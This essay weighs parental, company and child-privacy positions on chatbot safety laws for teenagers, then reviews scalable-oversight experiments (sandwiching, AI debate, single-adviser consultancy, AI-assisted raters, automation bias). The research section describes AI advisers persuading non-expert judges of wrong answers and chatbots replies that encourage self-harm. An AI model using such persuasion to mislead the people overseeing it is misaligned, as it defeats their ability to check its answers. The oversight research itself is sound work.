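**Parents should decide.** American law has long presumed that parents have the maturity and judgment their children lack, and that affection leads them to act in their children's interests. The US Supreme Court set out this view in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who wanted to place their children in state mental hospitals. By that reasoning, a mother who knows that her son uses a chatbot to practise for a debate should be able to let him use it for a third hour, even if a legislator thinks that is too long for the average teenager.

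The Court acknowledged that some parents neglect or abuse their children, but saw this as a reason for caution, not for abandoning a presumption that is right about most families. It still required a neutral person, such as a hospital doctor, to check that a child met the criteria for admission. Chatbot alerts have a similar check if reviewers consider whether a parent could be dangerous, but reviewers know far less than a doctor who has met the child.

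**Companies should offer tools and let families choose.** TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the time limits in an earlier version of Adam's Law. It argued that a companionship app and a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school should not face the same limits. Meta's chief legal officer, CJ Mahoney, said the settlement would "empower parents to easily manage" their children's access.

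This argument is strongest for older teenagers, because a two-hour cap applies equally to revising chemistry and talking to a fictional boyfriend. But if families have to choose protection, most children may not get it, since few parents link accounts. TechNet responds that companies should assess each product's risks and tailor its safeguards, so protection wouldn't depend only on parents. That is reasonable if the assessments are honest, but TechNet also opposed compulsory outside audits, which would help the public find out whether they are.

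**Products should be safe without parents having to do the work.** The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported the bill partly because parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". When Newsom signed the state's new laws on children and technology, he similarly said that parents "can't compete" with the engineering. This position fits the evidence on uptake of parental controls, and products built this way also protect children whose parents are absent or overwhelmed.

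Critics of California's AB 1064 fear that companies could comply only by banning minors. A coalition of technology groups gave the example of a teenager who asks about healthy eating. Most teenagers would find the answer useful, but one with an eating disorder the chatbot may not know about might take it as encouragement. The California Legislature's analysis described the bill as narrower than its critics feared, with a closed list of the most harmful behaviours.

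Adam's Law handles this better by requiring companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging disordered eating, so one harmful reply does not automatically break the law. But the compromise weakened protection. According to the bill's history at CalMatters (2026), one draft would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors, but the final version has no such general duty.

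**Young people have their own right to privacy.** The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy, including at home. In 2021 the committee that oversees the convention advised that parents' monitoring of online activity should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing maturity, and that children should not need a parent's consent to use online counselling. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it does not bind American companies at home.

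A parent who has lost a child to suicide might reply that privacy matters little if it hides a plan to die. Defenders of privacy can accept an exception for emergencies and still ask who should be told. A crisis line, or an adult the child has chosen, can respond without the parent reading everything else. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, argues that companies too readily treat safety and privacy as opposites. The article's examples are about age checks, such as estimating a user's age on their own device so that the company collects less data.

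Adam's Law partly accepts this position. A company can use the crisis line instead of alerting a parent, and can't rely on an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. But the company first has to know about the danger. Reviewers have a reason to choose the crisis line for a girl who has told the chatbot that her father hits her, provided they see that message, but not for a boy who has never mentioned that his parents would throw him out for being gay.

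The law doesn't repeat its exception for dangerous homes in the rule on the later notice, which must go to a parent "if practicable" after a child has seriously self-harmed. It also doesn't stop parents from requesting their child's personal information under California's general privacy law, so a company that keeps messages out of its alerts might still have to disclose some of them later.

### How a parent's role can affect a lawsuit

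A rule that gives parents a role can also help a company defend itself in court. In its response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which prohibit anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian. Among other arguments, it said that Adam's use was unauthorised. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI had designed it to work.

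The consent rule required almost nothing of OpenAI, which did not have to check whether a parent had agreed. If a court accepted the argument, a company could reduce its liability by assigning parents a task that many have never heard of. Parental controls could support a similar defence, because a company could show that a parent had ignored its invitation or left quiet hours off.

Courts have not decided how much weight such arguments deserve. In the Florida lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a judge rejected Character.AI's defence that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and let the case continue on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. Under that theory, lawyers examine the company's design as well as the family's conduct. But the parties settled, so the court made no final decision on who was to blame.

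Adam's Law makes the division of responsibility clearer in some cases. If a company breaks the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or harmful replies and a child suffers actual harm as a result, the child can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. For example, the family can sue if a 14-year-old with no linked parent is harmed by talking to a chatbot for four hours a day because the company failed to apply the time limit.

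If the father had linked an account and raised the limit to four hours, the company would have followed the law by letting him, so the family would need another ground to sue. The family could still sue if the company had failed to take reasonable measures against replies encouraging self-harm, because a parent's settings don't remove that duty. The law doesn't specify whether a court could hold the father partly responsible.

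The statute also preserves companies' duties under other laws, so a company that complies with it can still face claims that its chatbot was defective. Another California law, which the California Governor's Office (2025) announced alongside SB 243, prevents companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

Promises to parents can also create legal risk for a company. The states' case against Meta concerned what the company had told the public about its products, and the proposed settlement would prohibit further misleading statements about its safety features. Under a rule like that, a company that advertised alerts to parents while knowing they often failed could face legal action even if no law required the alerts.

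## Experiments with non-expert judges of AI answers

A law can give parents alerts and settings, but it can't make them good at judging what those alerts mean. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, have for several years studied the related question of whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. They call methods for doing this scalable oversight. Participants in their experiments judge answers to exam questions or claims about stories, which is very different from judging a conversation with a teenager in distress. But the researchers can check those judgments against an answer key, which research on guardians almost never has.

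### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, an AI system has more knowledge of a task than a group of non-experts but is less reliable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the system without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the design in 2021, gave the example of medical advice. A language model was trained on a great deal of medical research and a great deal of nonsense, and people without medical training try to get only the sound advice from it.

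*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version. The questions were multiple-choice, so an answer key could replace the experts. Participants could only chat with the model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer each story question, which was too little time to read the story.

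| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People using the model did about ten percentage points better than the model alone. They said it helped to ask for specific facts before asking about the whole question. Some asked the model whether each possible answer was true or false, starting a new chat each time, to check whether its answers were consistent.

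The experiment had only five people per task. The researchers also left out the best performer on each task, because those two people beat the model without any help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Even so, when their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

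### When people do worse than the AI they are checking

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, doubted that clever questioning explained this success. They reanalysed the exam-question data and found that participants were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

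The researchers then gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75%, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Showing them AI-written arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

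More time and better tools did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 paid freelancers saw an AI answer to each of 48 questions, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

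It is hard to improve on a good adviser because people also reject some of its correct answers. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. People accept a share *a* of its correct answers and reject a share *b* of its wrong ones. Then

people's accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the AI is right 75% of the time and people reject 10% of its correct answers, they lose 7.5 percentage points of accuracy and must catch 30% of its errors to match the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, rejecting 10% of its correct answers lowers their accuracy by 9.5 points, so they would do worse than the AI even if they caught every error. A parent deciding whether to believe an alert faces a similar problem but doesn't know how often the alerts are right, because OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

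### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving the judge two AI advisers who argue against each other. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side will usually win. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Each debate worked as follows:

1. The judge, who has not read the story, sees a question with two possible answers and estimates how likely each one is.
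2. Two debaters, who can read the whole story, write opening statements at the same time. Each defends a different answer and may include short quotes, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and updates the estimate.
4. The debaters reply in turn and can attack each other's claims.
5. The judge either decides or accepts a small penalty for another round.

Afterwards, the judge learns the correct answer and receives a score:

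score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the correct answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42, while one who assigns 80% to the wrong answer scores −2.42, which is worse than the −1 for answering "50–50" at the start. This scoring rewards judges for admitting doubt, but no one scores parents this way.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. The adviser defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge didn't know which. With human debaters and advisers, many from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. Advisers who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, they had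 failed to get the key evidence from the adviser.

Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the debaters and advisers (78% with debate, 80% with a single adviser). One likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could often catch it without an opponent's help.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clearer result with AI debaters optimised to be persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, so these judges were not typical members of the public. In a further experiment with AI models as judges, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when single advisers were more persuasive.

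### Judges who already have an opinion

Parents have strong opinions about their own children, whereas hardly anyone who judges answers about an obscure science fiction story has a prior opinion about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who did have prior opinions. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with AI debate and went from 61% to 60% with a single AI adviser.

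In 140 sessions, the judge started with the correct answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges were still right at the end. Judges were more likely to keep a correct answer after a debate, although they remained overconfident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed another advantage of the earlier experiments, a hidden text for debaters to quote from. Its debaters had only a more capable model's knowledge of subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51% before, 49% after). An accuracy of 58% is not much to rely on, and part of the gain may be illusory, because the debate group started below 50% and would have improved by guessing at random.

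When the researchers combined several people's judgments by voting, accuracy after a debate reached 63%, or 65% if they gave more weight to confident judges. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Debate did not consistently help weaker AI models acting as judges, so replacing the human judge with such a model isn't an easy solution.

Debate may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues with four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

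### AI help for human raters

AI companies employ people to rate their models' answers, and increasingly give these raters an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested what such an assistant should show. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker was right about 88% of the time and individual raters 75%, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences it was least sure about.

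On those sentences, unaided raters were right 69% of the time. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotes from web pages were right 73% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve significantly overall. When the researchers used the AI's verdicts for cases where its confidence was high and gave the rest to groups of raters who saw the evidence, accuracy rose to 91%, higher than for the AI alone.

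Once raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and an assistant that also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The results for less practised raters are probably more relevant to guardians, since most parents will receive few alerts.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 3,957 questions, including whether a chatbot was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Without help, groups of three raters got 62.5% right and the AI got 65.3%. The raters and the AI made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

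Two kinds of AI help hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy (61.7% and 64.5%). But on questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36% to between 21% and 22%. The drop is large, though the researchers did not treat the comparison as a test of cause and effect. Human checks are most valuable when the AI is wrong, and in those cases the assisted raters were more likely to repeat its mistakes.

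Chatbot alerts carry a similar danger if a company's reviewers see the software's verdict before they read a conversation. Their approval would then add less protection than it seems to. Reviewers could write down their own judgment first, an approach Shi and colleagues also suggest testing for raters.

### Automation bias and the need for feedback

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. A parent might therefore believe a false alert despite good evidence that the child is fine, or stop worrying about a withdrawn child because no alert has arrived. Alert fatigue leads to the opposite mistake of ignoring correct alerts.

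People deferred to automated advice before chatbots existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also describes an experiment in which giving people a model's score did not make their decisions more accurate, and sometimes increased racial disparities in them. Laws often require a human to oversee automated decisions, but this does little good if that person nearly always agrees with the machine.

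People may be more careful when the outcome matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many participants in the nine were online workers with no stake in the task. Experts doing something close to their real job showed little or no bias. These studies can't show whether the experts were protected by their expertise or by their stake in the outcome. Parents have a lot at stake but no expertise.

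Caring about the answer may not be enough if people never find out whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and similar subjects with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the correct answer at first, and others always argued for the wrong one.

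| Did participants learn the correct answers? | Persuaded by an adviser that had been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted the bad adviser at least as much as the good one. Feedback didn't fully protect them. In one experiment, advisers that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question that the participants had been unsure about. Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

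### How a guardian's task differs

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. A guardian who receives an alert also hears from only one source. But the company presumably isn't trying to mislead parents half the time, so guardians should do better than the judges who faced a deliberately dishonest adviser.

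| | Judges in experiments | Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often 7 to 20 minutes per question | Seconds to read an alert, perhaps at night, then days to follow it up |
| Incentive | Pay, sometimes with a bonus or ranking | The safety of a child or friend |
| Access to the text | Usually quotes or the AI's full answer | No messages from ChatGPT or Meta AI, unless the user shows them |
| Checkable answer | Yes | Rarely |
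| Feedback on errors | After each question in several experiments | Late, unclear or none |
| Who writes the summary | Opposing debaters, a single adviser or an AI assistant | The company that runs the chatbot |

The finding about feedback probably applies to guardians, since it doesn't depend on the subject of the questions. Suppose a mother receives an alert and asks her son about it, and he says he was joking. If nothing happens in the following weeks, she still doesn't know whether the alert was false, her son was lying or her question helped him, so she can't learn from her own experience how far to trust the next alert. The company could ask many families what they found and then tell parents roughly how often its alerts are justified.

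ChatGPT's alerts give parents a verdict without evidence. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, a bare verdict from an AI assistant helped raters when it was right and did not significantly mislead them when it was wrong. When the assistant added its reasoning or its confidence, raters relied too much on wrong verdicts. A longer alert with a persuasive AI-written explanation could therefore be worse than a short one. Quotes from the conversation would probably help parents judge, but they would expose the teenager's private words. The time of the conversation and how often the subject came up would reveal much less.

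Guardians also rarely get to assess what the AI has written, whereas people in the experiments did. ChatGPT's alerts and Meta's topic summaries describe what the teenager raised but not how the chatbot replied. If a chatbot encourages a girl to skip meals, her parents may learn that she discussed disordered eating but not that the chatbot made it worse. The company has an obvious interest in leaving that out, and there is no opponent to point out the omission.

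The teenager is best placed to do so, having read the whole conversation and being able to show it to a parent. A parent who asks about an alert may therefore hear two accounts, somewhat like the judge of a debate. The comparison has limits, because a frightened teenager may deny everything and the company's staff won't be there to reply. But the chance of hearing both accounts is another reason for parents to ask before deciding what an alert means.

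Most alarms raised by parents would be false, as with the school monitoring software, because few teenagers are in danger in any given week. The accuracy figures from the debate experiments do not apply directly to parents, since each of the two answers in those experiments was equally likely to be correct. If 10 of 1,000 teenagers were in danger, and parents who read the chats were right about 84% of the teenagers in danger and 84% of the others, the same accuracy as judges had after human debates, only about 5% of the worried parents would be right.

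A wrong judgment may also matter less at home than these figures suggest. A judge has to choose an answer, but a parent can respond to an alert by asking "How have you been sleeping?" without deciding whether the alert is right. If the teenager is fine, a gentle question does little harm. Accuracy matters much more when the response is drastic, such as calling the police or taking away the phone a teenager uses to talk to friends.

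Researchers could adapt sandwiching to test this. Clinicians would write conversations between a chatbot and fictional teenagers, only some of whom are in danger. Parents would then receive alerts about these teenagers, including some false alerts. Some parents would see only the verdict, others would also see the time and frequency, and others would see a few quotes. Each parent would describe what they would do, and clinicians who had read the full conversation would rate the plan. The test would miss the advantage parents have when they know the child, but it would show which kind of alert leads untrained people to a sensible response and how often a false alert leads to a harmful one.
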